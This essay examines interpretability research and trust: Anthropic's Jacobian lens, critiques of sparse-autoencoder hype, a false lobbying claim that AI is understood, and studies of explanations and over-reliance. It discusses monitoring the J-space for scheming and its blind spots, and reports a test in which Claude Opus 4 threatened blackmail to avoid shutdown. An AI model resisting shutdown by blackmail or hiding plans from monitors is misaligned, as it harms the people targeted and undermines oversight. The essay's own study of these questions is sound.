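Anthropic had earlier described its research as tracing a model's thoughts. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), it described reading them, and announced that it could see "what Claude is thinking but not saying". Its tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a pattern of internal activity for each word in the model's vocabulary. The pattern for "spider" is the one that on average makes Claude more likely to say "spider" now or later. Researchers can apply the lens while the model works and read off a list of words. Anthropic calls the collection of these patterns the J-space and compares it to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems.

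The researchers tested the idea by swapping patterns. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the word "spider" appears in the J-space before it answers 8. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", Claude answered 6. They also replaced "France" with "China", and Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match.

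Anthropic's post described the China swap without reporting how often such swaps worked. *J-Space* (2026), an independent article on the AI website Hugging Face, reports the figures from the research paper. Swaps at ordinary strength produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and doubling the strength raised this to 101 (53%). These results are meaningful because a random change would rarely produce "Beijing", but the single example in the post makes the control look more reliable than it was.

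The lens looks for patterns linked to single words, so it can also miss ideas that do not fit into one word and anything the model represents in a form it cannot yet put into words. A model could therefore pursue a harmful plan while nothing suspicious appeared in the list. In the post, Anthropic called the lens "an imperfect tool" and wrote that the J-space accounted for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity.

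Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) made clear that Anthropic had not shown that Claude feels anything, and noted that the research paper used the word "conscious" more than 200 times. It also repeated the company's suggestion that monitoring the J-space could be key to detecting scheming. The story did not mention the blind spot or the success rate of the swaps. The debate over consciousness may have distracted from the more practical question of how well the tool works.

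Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on its report. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache, are neuroscientists known for developing the workspace theory. They wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) after several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher who was revising the report partly in response to their questions. They called the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". The commentators did scrutinize the work from outside the company, but Anthropic chose them, and the result supported Dehaene and Naccache's own theory.

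### Stephen Casper's critique

Casper tried to make his criticism of Anthropic testable. On 5 May 2024, he listed ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do and gave each a probability. The paper, on Claude 3 Sonnet, came out on 21 May, and he published his assessment in *EIS XIII* the same day.

| Prediction | Probability | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| People judge whether the text that activates a feature makes sense | 99% | Yes |
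| Researchers turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE that beats standard methods | 20% | No |
| Running a model through its SAE removes abilities that the SAE never saw in training | 20% | No |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No |
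| Using the SAE to flag unusual inputs | 15% | No |
| Making a model more robust by disturbing its SAE features in training | 10% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits, not ones chosen to suit the features found | 5% | No |

The paper gained 1 − p points for each prediction it met and lost p points for each one it missed, where p is the probability Casper had given that prediction. It gained 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points for the three it met and lost 1 point in total for the seven it missed, for a score of −0.74. Casper's probabilities implied that the paper would meet 3.74 of the ten predictions on average, and it met three.

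The score is weaker evidence against the paper than it seems, because Casper's own probabilities gave a 33% chance that the paper would meet none of the last seven predictions, if they were independent. They probably were not, since a team that skips one practical test may well skip others, which makes missing all seven even more likely. The paper did somewhat worse than he expected, but the score cannot show why.

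His case therefore depends more on what he wrote about the paper itself. He praised its "brilliant experiments" but objected to sweeping statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" and a description of the features as "highly abstract: multilingual, multimodal, and generalizing between concrete and abstract references". He also objected to the paper's opening claim about the company's earlier success with a small model. He called these motte-and-bailey claims, which have a bold reading that impresses people and a modest one that the speaker can retreat to when challenged. For example, there is good evidence that sparse autoencoders produce some interpretable features, but a reader may take the first statement to mean that the features in general are interpretable.

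Casper also complained that the paper did not cite earlier work on interpretability illusions, such as the study of BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, and that Anthropic did not submit such papers to peer review. He said the company and its employees promoted each new result heavily and seemed to have arranged for the New York Times story to appear alongside the paper, though he thought the story included helpful criticism. His main complaint was that Anthropic had not shown that its methods beat simpler ones at a practical task. For these reasons, he wrote that he was "beginning to be concerned" about safety-washing.

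Several people defended Anthropic in the comments. One, Cody Rushing, pointed out that the paper had a section on the researchers' inability to evaluate their results, and that Anthropic's Chris Olah had told the Times that there were "lots of other challenges ahead of us". The defence is fair, but Olah said in the same sentence that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". Another commenter argued that it was important to learn whether the method worked on large models, that outsiders could not run that experiment, and that eye-catching results help build excitement about the field.

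A third asked whether steering counted as a practical task. Casper replied that the researchers had chosen edits to suit the features they had already found, and had not compared their method with other ways of editing a model. He slightly overstated the lack of comparison, since Templeton and colleagues had built simple probes from the same few examples and found that steering with the probes mostly failed, even where steering with features worked. But they tried this in only a few cases, and acknowledged that they had not rigorously compared their features with other steering methods.

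Casper seems right about the missing comparisons and the sweeping sentences. The charge of safety-washing has less support, because young fields often produce demonstrations before practical tools, and a company that sincerely cared about safety might have published the same paper. In a follow-up later in 2024, Casper still thought the paper was somewhat overhyped, but he called Golden Gate Claude impressive and thought mechanistic interpretability might be about to become useful.

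The two sides still worked together despite the dispute. Casper, Batson and Lindsey all co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's unsolved problems. A small Manifold prediction market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, let people bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved to "no" in June 2025, but the market's creator only presumed that they had not and waited briefly for anyone to object.

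Anthropic does not appear to have answered the charge of safety-washing directly. Amodei conceded part of the underlying criticism in 2025, when he wrote that there was "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". The company can be very careful when it addresses specialists. In *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), its researchers asked readers to treat their early results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. A month later, the company told the public that it could see what Claude was thinking.

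### Do such comparisons persuade people?

Psychologists have studied a similar question about neuroscience. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues gave people good explanations of psychological findings and bad ones that merely restated the findings. They added irrelevant neuroscience to half of the explanations, such as a remark that brain scans had shown activity in a certain area. This made the bad explanations more satisfying to adults without training in the field and to students taking a neuroscience course, but not to experts.

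Also in 2008, McCabe and Castel reported in *Seeing is Believing* that pictures of brains had a similar effect. In one experiment, students read articles with faulty reasoning, such as a claim that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing math activate the same part of the brain. They rated the reasoning more highly when the article came with a brain image than with a bar chart or no picture.

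The result for pictures has not replicated well. For *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013), Michael and colleagues ran ten replication experiments with nearly 2,000 people, combined their data with the original results, and found that the image had little or no influence. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues did replicate the result for words in 2015, finding that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more appealing. Adding brain images made no further difference.

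"Microscope" and "MRI" are words, so the more robust finding is the relevant one. But that finding is about how satisfying people find an explanation, and someone can enjoy an account of how a chatbot writes poetry without trusting the chatbot more. The metaphors also explain something about the method, unlike the irrelevant neuroscience in these experiments.

One study of AI metaphors suggests that the effect on trust could even go the other way. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe and colleagues had people work with what they believed was an AI assistant, though a human was writing its replies. The researchers described the assistant with metaphors that suggested more or less competence, such as a trained professional or a toddler. People were keener to try an assistant described as highly competent, but those who had used one rated it more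 favourably if it had been described as less competent, perhaps because it exceeded their expectations.

No published experiment seems to have tested the metaphors of interpretability in this way. Researchers could do so fairly easily by describing the same finding to one group as a brain scan and to another as a partial statistical analysis, stating the same limits to both. They could then ask each group how likely the model is to hide something that the method missed.

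## Has a false claim that AI is understood reached lawmakers?

Yes, and the best-documented case dates from 2023. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) falsely told politicians in Washington and London that the AI industry had solved the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining why a model produces a given output. Casper linked the policy memo containing this claim to Anthropic's publicity.

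### What the firm told lawmakers

The firm made the claim in at least three documents. One was a letter to President Biden in early November 2023, days after he signed an executive order on AI. The letter defended open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, signed it, along with the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta. The signatories acknowledged that advocates of safety rules often bring up the black-box nature of AI, but claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* quotes the sentence. It is part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of human extinction from AI.

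The firm used the same sentence in its evidence to a House of Lords committee studying large language models. The firm also argued in that submission, *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, that academics could not help develop such models without open-source versions, and that "overbearing regulations" could hand the West's lead to China.

It is unclear whether the Lords or the president heard the claim first. According to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, the committee's call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, which would put the submission before the letter. *If Anyone Builds It* puts the submission after the letter. A passage in the submission about Britain's national security begins by calling "America's AI leadership" crucial, so the firm had probably adapted something it wrote for Americans, though not necessarily the letter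 to Biden.

Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, repeated the claim to the US Senate on 6 December 2023, at a forum on AI risk held by Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues. The forum's title included the phrase "doomsday scenarios". Participants submitted statements of up to five pages beforehand, according to Bourgon (2023), *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*. Bourgon, who runs a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued in his that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable systems. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, argued against prohibiting or inhibiting open-source AI and warned that large companies would exploit a licensing system to keep out startups. He began by criticising people who predict catastrophe with "minimal or no data". He also wrote that recent advances "have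 now solved" the black box problem, but he named no advance and cited no research.

Casado's argument depended on the claim that the black-box problem had been solved. He reasoned that open-source software is safe because huge numbers of people read the code and find its flaws, and that heavy regulation is therefore unnecessary. But nobody can read a model's billions of numbers this way, so thousands of people could download a model with a hidden fault without noticing it. The comparison with ordinary software works only if researchers can explain what the numbers do.

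Casado had better arguments available. Outside researchers can test an open model more thoroughly than one they can reach only through a company's website, and they can run interpretability experiments on it, so in that sense it is less of a black box. But he cannot have meant this, because he defined the problem as models' reasoning not being "explainable", and publishing a model does not explain its reasoning.

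### How researchers and signatories responded

Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher known for his work on sparse autoencoders, said in 2024 that the claim "we don't understand how neural networks work" was quite accurate.

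Carmack, who runs a startup that aims to build human-level AI, later said he "hadn't proofread" the letter. He called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado also acknowledged, when pressed, that it was untrue. *If Anyone Builds It* reports both admissions, and a commenter on *EIS XIII* traced them to a post on X by the journalist Garrison Lovely. Neither account quotes Casado, so it is hard to tell how much he conceded. *If Anyone Builds It* also reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

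Carmack evidently supported the letter's conclusion without checking one of the reasons for it, and other signatories may have done the same. An official who saw LeCun's name might still have assumed that a leading AI scientist had vouched for every sentence. A long list of experts can show lawmakers that a policy has support, but it doesn't make each factual claim behind the policy more reliable.

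A result from the following year shows that the field was still far from solving the problem. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, asked Llama 3.1-8B, a small Meta model, whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it wrongly chose 9.11. A tool they had built to describe in English what tended to activate each part of the model linked some of the strongest activity to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed the activity linked to dates and verses, the model answered correctly.

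Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book behind If Anyone Builds It, applauded when he saw the demonstration. He had never watched someone find the cause of a language model's mistake and remove it, but he noted that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line computer program. Yudkowsky is a prominent pessimist about AI, but less pessimistic specialists also reject the firm's claim. Nanda, who co-wrote Sharkey and colleagues' review of the field's unsolved problems, said in a later podcast, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He thought interpretability had already achieved useful things, but he did not expect it to provide the robust guarantees some people want.

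### Who caused the misconception?

In the comments on *EIS XIII*, Cody Rushing and Nanda blamed this error on a16z, not on Anthropic, and Nanda accused the firm of telling "bald faced lies to major governments". Casper largely agreed, but he replied that when people in government come to believe the problem is solved, "we have to ask where this misconception came from".

The dates weaken his answer to that question. The sweeping sentence he cited about sparse autoencoders comes from Anthropic's May 2024 paper, published more than five months after Casado's statement to the Senate. Earlier publicity is a more plausible source of the claim. In October 2023 Anthropic promoted its success in finding features in a small, one-layer language model, and someone at Casado's firm could have seen this a few weeks before the letter to Biden and concluded far too much from it. But if the firm met the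 Lords committee's September deadline, it made the claim before that publicity began.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, took a position between the two sides. He thought others systematically overrated the Anthropic team's work, and that the team could do more to prevent this. He found this especially worrying in a field that aims, among other things, to detect subtle and dangerous failures. Another commenter suggested that researchers write defensively to make their statements harder for people with an agenda to misuse, but admitted this might not be worth the effort.

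Clearer caveats in research papers would probably not have helped much here, because a16z cited no paper and could ignore them. Most of the responsibility therefore lies with the firm, which made a specific factual claim to governments and could have asked any interpretability researcher whether it was true. It is harder to establish whether the firm lied. Nanda infers that it did from how obvious the error was, but Carmack's account suggests that at least one signatory did not check the claim. Such carelessness would still be serious in evidence that a firm submits to influence the law.

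### Did the claim change any policy?

The evidence that it did is weak. In Britain, the Lords committee reached some conclusions that would have pleased the firm. In its February 2024 report, the committee found that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should do more to promote opportunities, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs and generative AI* (2024). The committee also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules to suit themselves. Its chair, Tina Stowell, later told the Lords that the government "must avoid policies that limit open source AI development", according to Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*.

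This resembles what a16z had asked for, but that does not show that the firm persuaded the committee, let alone that the sentence about black boxes did. A peer could favour open-source AI because it helps small companies compete, whether or not anyone understands the models. In its 2024 report, *Governance of AI*, the House of Commons science committee still called the black box "perhaps the most far-reaching" of the challenges that AI poses, and warned that the reasoning behind a model's recommendations might be "strictly unknowable".

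In the United States, the firm did not quickly get what it wanted. Three months after the letter, Ben Horowitz was still complaining that parts of Biden's order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, later consulted the public about open models. The concerns it listed included a lack of effective oversight and the ease with which people could adapt such models to cause harm.

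Schumer's closing remarks at the Senate forum were similarly conditional. He said that competition in the open-source community could help make AI safer, but only if leading developers changed their approach (*Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, 2023). Biden's order was still in force in December 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported that Donald Trump planned to scale it back. Trump revoked it the following month, after he had taken office and more than a year after the letter, so the letter is unlikely to explain the revocation.

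None of this rules out influence that left no public record. A senator's aide might have read Casado's statement, stopped worrying about opaque models and never mentioned why. Showing that would require staff notes, early drafts or interviews, and even then it would be hard to separate the effect of one sentence from that of the rest of the lobbying.

The case against strict regulation does not depend on the claim that AI is understood. Dawn Song, a computer scientist who discussed AI rules alongside Casado at a Fortune event in 2024, also criticised rushed proposals with unforeseen consequences. She wanted a better understanding of AI's risks and more transparency about how companies design models. Her proposal makes sense only if important things remain unknown. In July 2026 the firm signed a new letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which defended open models partly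 on the grounds that they reduce costs and increase competition.

### The opposite message: nobody understands these models

Leaders of large AI companies have publicly said the opposite of what a16z told lawmakers. In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that outsiders are right to be alarmed that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more relaxed at an event in Geneva, saying that nobody understands a human brain neuron by neuron either, yet people can follow rules and explain their thinking when asked.

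Some critics think this talk of mystery also serves the companies. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) accepts that researchers cannot fully explain the connections inside a model. But he objects that companies and commentators let this gap obscure what companies do know, such as which training data, hidden instructions and safety measures they chose. He calls these choices design decisions. He notes that earlier campaigners against "black boxes" were mostly concerned with this kind of secrecy, for example in the systems banks use to decide on loans.

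The sociologist Alondra Nelson made a similar argument in a 2026 talk on "algorithmic agnotology" (agnotology is the study of how ignorance is produced). According to a summary of the talk, *When the “Black Box Problem” Becomes the Default Message*, she argued that companies seem to deliberately blur the line between what nobody can know and what they choose not to publish. The summary's examples of the latter include internal monitoring logs, unpublished safety tests, and system cards published only on the day a model is released, which leaves outsiders no chance to comment beforehand.

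A legislator could apply this distinction directly. A company that can't explain why its model gave a particular answer can still say which tests it ran and what they found. The charge of deliberate confusion has less support, because neither Salvaggio nor the summary of Nelson's talk describes a company that avoided a lawmaker's question by saying its model is a black box. Opacity also loses companies business. Amodei complains that it keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses, in some cases for legal reasons.

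Salvaggio's main example does not fit the charge well either. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where an engineer planned to shut the model down and emails implied he was having an affair. The model threatened blackmail in 84% of the runs. Salvaggio objects that the testers set up the drama and that coverage focused on AI's mysterious inner workings. But Anthropic had disclosed that the scenario left the model a choice between blackmail and accepting shutdown, and the line he quotes about a black box came from Axios.

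## Do explanations make expert users trust wrong models?

Researchers test whether explanations make people trust wrong models by showing them a model's advice, with or without an explanation, and counting how often they follow the advice when it is wrong. In several of these experiments, explanations made lay people more likely to accept wrong advice. There is less evidence on experts. It suggests that explanations often fail to help them notice a bad model, but not that explanations make them trust it more.

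The best-known experiments, from 2018 to 2023, used post-hoc explanations or models simple enough to display in full. They therefore indicate how people respond to explanations in general, but are only indirect evidence about today's language models.

### How to measure appropriate reliance

People rely on a model appropriately when they accept its right answers and overrule its wrong ones. Measuring this requires both the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. Accepting too many wrong answers is over-reliance, and rejecting too many right ones is under-reliance. A good explanation widens the gap between the two acceptance rates.

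Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One group of people sees only the answers, a second also sees a persuasive explanation, and a third also sees an explanation that reveals some of the model's mistakes.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Revealing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 13 | 7 |
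| Total answers accepted | 82 | 91 | 79 |
| Correct final decisions | 82 | 85 | 85 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a rise in trust proves nothing by itself. Users accept more answers with the persuasive explanation and fewer with the revealing one, yet both groups make 85 correct decisions. The persuasive explanation improves the score only because the model is usually right, so accepting more of its answers leads to more correct decisions. Users who see the persuasive explanation also accept 13 of the model's mistakes, compared with 7 for the other group, so the revealing explanation is much safer if those mistakes are missed tumours.

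Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of whether explanations help, especially when the model is much better at the task than the people are. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tabulated eight earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to help, and concluded that the model would have done better alone. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51.1% unaided and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone scored 87.0%. People in that experiment could raise their scores just by agreeing with the model more often, even if they knew nothing about fake reviews.

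Some studies include no wrong advice. To keep the study short, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so a participant who always followed it would have earned a perfect score. The paper acknowledges the lack of wrong advice as a limitation.

How much people say they trust a model may not match how closely they follow it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that people were a quarter of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, in a simple model whose workings they could see than in a complex one whose workings were hidden. But they followed the two models equally closely, and the difference in confidence disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

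### Clinicians and biased models

The most informative study of experts is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomised experiment published in the medical journal JAMA. Its participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

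Each clinician saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three, from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan article by Malcom and Smith about research at the university, gives the example of a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas the model had used. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

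Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how far it rose or fell with each kind of help.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased predictions clearly did harm, and the heatmaps did little to prevent it. Jabbour and colleagues estimate the improvement from the heatmaps at 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the true effect could be a small additional harm or a worthwhile benefit. Their conclusion that explanations "did not mitigate this harmful effect" is a little too firm for an interval that wide.

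The study shows that experts follow bad models and that a common kind of explanation is a poor safeguard against this, which matters because US guidance had recommended explanations partly for that purpose. Clinicians who saw no explanation lost at least as much accuracy, so the heatmaps did not cause the misplaced trust, though critics sometimes cite the study as if they did. Malcom and Smith's title correctly says "despite explanations".

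A heatmap could fail to alert a clinician to a flawed model because the clinician has to notice that the bright area lies over bone, remember that bones thin with age, work out that the model is using bone density as a clue to age, and then discount the prediction. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that the clinician must understand both "what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". A clinician who sees only that the bright area is on the chest might be reassured.

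Smaller studies also suggest that explanations add little to a model's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

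The review judged only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, to have a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians gave heatmaps high ratings for trust and clarity. Those ratings may help a company sell a heatmap tool, but they do not measure whether a clinician using it would notice a mistake.

More explanation does not always produce more trust. *What is Interpretable?* (2018) tested a decision-support system on 14 doctors and found that additional evidence about a prediction sometimes failed to raise their confidence, perhaps because there was too much to take in. The study also asked 30 computer scientists to predict an average doctor's ratings, and their predictions differed from what the doctors reported. Fourteen doctors are too few for firm conclusions, but the mismatch is a reason to test how readers respond to an explanation instead of asking its designers.

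### Data scientists and their own tools

The people who read interpretability findings inside an AI company are more like data scientists, who build models and decide whether they are ready, than clinicians, who use models that someone else built. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied how data scientists used two popular tools. One was a transparent model that adds up a separate contribution from each input and plots these contributions on charts. The other was SHAP, a post-hoc method that scores how much each input contributed to a prediction.

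The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted from 1994 American census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For instance, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a suspicious spike in the predictions at that age. Four of the 11 noticed something wrong. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under three names.

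On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One looked at the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The same person said of the tool, "It's very transparent, and that makes me trust it more." Others trusted a tool because it was publicly available and popular. Two participants instead relied on the tools too little, because the charts explained less than they had expected.

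Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the tools' normal charts. The rest saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important and vice versa. People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it and rated it just as ready for deployment. Across both groups, about two-thirds gave the model a favourable rating. For each type of chart, no more than 5.6% could accurately say what its scores meant.

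The paper concludes that data scientists "over-trust and misuse interpretability tools". The evidence for misuse is strong, since most participants could not read the charts and many did not realise it. The evidence that the tools caused the trust is weaker, because every participant had a tool and a group without one might have been just as willing to deploy the model. Many participants said they had relied on intuition or the model's test results, and one wrote that he or she would deploy the model because its performance numbers seemed good.

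Experience seems to help somewhat. People who had worked with machine learning for longer gave lower deployment ratings and were less confident that the model was reasonable. The correlation between experience and confidence was only −0.27, so experience accounted for about 7% of the variance in confidence, though Kaur and colleagues call the relationship strong. They had not planned this analysis in advance. Some highly experienced participants saw nothing wrong with the scrambled charts.

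### Lay people and simple models

Studies of lay people are larger and better isolate the effect of an explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a formula that added, among other things, $350,000 for every bathroom. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone.

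The researchers included two unusual apartments for which the formula gave a price that was much too high. One, which they had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected the model's price less than people who could not, even though they could see that the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to match the rest of the country, gave the same result. For the other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model's price.

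Seeing a formula with only two inputs did help people predict the model's output. This is a warning for interpretability in general, because someone can understand how a model works and still fail to notice its mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 crowd workers to do one of three text-based tasks, with about 100 people in each condition. Two tasks were to decide whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive, and the third was to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people working alone, so that copying the model would not be a good strategy. In the review tasks, they paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying the model because it was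 right 84% of the time.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the model's recommendation and its confidence. When they also saw highlights of the words that most influenced the model, they scored 88%. Explanations also brought no significant overall improvement for books and law questions, compared with showing only the recommendation and confidence.

That flat result combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the model's chosen answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For a model that is right on 42 of 50 reviews, a gain of one percentage point on those 42 cancels a loss of about five points on the other eight, so average accuracy can stay the same while people become much worse at catching the model's mistakes.

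The book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to be wary of the model because its mistakes on books were easy to see. Participants also reported ignoring the AI most often on this task.

An explanation may not need any content to increase trust. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) takes its idea from a psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the favour was small, 60% of people agreed to a request with no reason, 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush, and 93% agreed if she said only that she had to make copies.

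Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people with IT backgrounds to use a mock nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants received no explanations, ten received real ones, and ten received empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The group given empty explanations rated the app about as trustworthy as the group given real ones did, and generally more trustworthy than the group given none did. Four people in each group that received explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without them did.

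The result resembles the finding that irrelevant neuroscience makes bad explanations more satisfying, but the evidence for it is much weaker. With ten people per group, a split of four to none would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The salad was also not clearly a mistake, since the mother wanted to lose weight and would eat it if the alternatives were much worse.

Other experiments suggest that poor explanations can make people trust a model less. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants received "bogus" explanations that sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked. Fewer people with the bogus explanations followed the AI, and participants tended to go with their own intuitions. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*,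 Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, even though they had watched it perform.

These results suggest that people judge a model partly by how sensible its explanation looks. A sensible-looking explanation can make a bad model seem better than it is, and a strange one can make a good model seem worse.

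### When explanations help people catch mistakes

Later experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues show that the effect of an explanation depends on how it is presented. In the third, participants estimated each price themselves before seeing the model. Those who then saw the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than similar participants in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout. Participants who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model, but the note almost eliminated this disadvantage.

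Both changes directed people's attention to the apartment as well as the model. An interpretability team could similarly ask colleagues to record their judgement of a model before reading the team's findings. It could also list, next to the main result, the cases where its method is least reliable, so that busy readers see them.

Showing people the evidence against a model's answer may also help. In one version of their experiment, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words supporting the opposite verdict as well as those supporting the model's. In a pilot study, this reduced the harm from wrong recommendations. The researchers thought that people who saw only one highlighted sentence might stop reading and miss a complaint at the end of a review.

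They then tried an adaptive version, which gave both sides only when the model was unsure. As intended, people became less likely to agree with the model when its confidence was low, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. People who doubt a recommendation still have to find the right answer, and on hard questions they may replace the model's mistake with their own.

Whether an explanation helps or misleads probably depends partly on how hard it is to check. If a satnav shows its route on a map, a driver who knows that a bridge is closed can see at a glance whether the route crosses it. A highlighted sentence in a review is also quick to check, because anyone can read it and see whether it is a complaint. A bright patch on an X-ray takes expertise to interpret, and a long argument may take as much work to check as the original question.

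This matters for language models, which can write a fluent justification for almost any answer. The closest comparison in these experiments is the law questions, for which one of the researchers wrote short arguments for the wrong choices in the same tone as the arguments for the right ones. People did worse when the model gave a wrong answer with such an argument. A human wrote those arguments, so the result does not show how people respond to a chatbot's own reasoning. But it suggests that a good-sounding reason is less useful than one people can check, such as a quotation from a document they can open.

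Explanations can also have benefits unrelated to trust. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (Schmidt and Biessmann, 2019) reported that explanations more than doubled people's productivity in labelling data. It also proposed a measure of when people rely too much on a model's predictions. A company could use this measure to check whether its staff were working faster only because they had stopped disagreeing with the model.

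### Would features and circuits have the same effect?

None of these experiments showed people a feature or a circuit and then measured whether they trusted a bad model more. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) came closer in subject, since it tested how well people could interpret individual units inside image-recognition models. It warned that explanations can give users "a false sense of trust" and lead to the deployment of faulty models, but its experiment did not test this.

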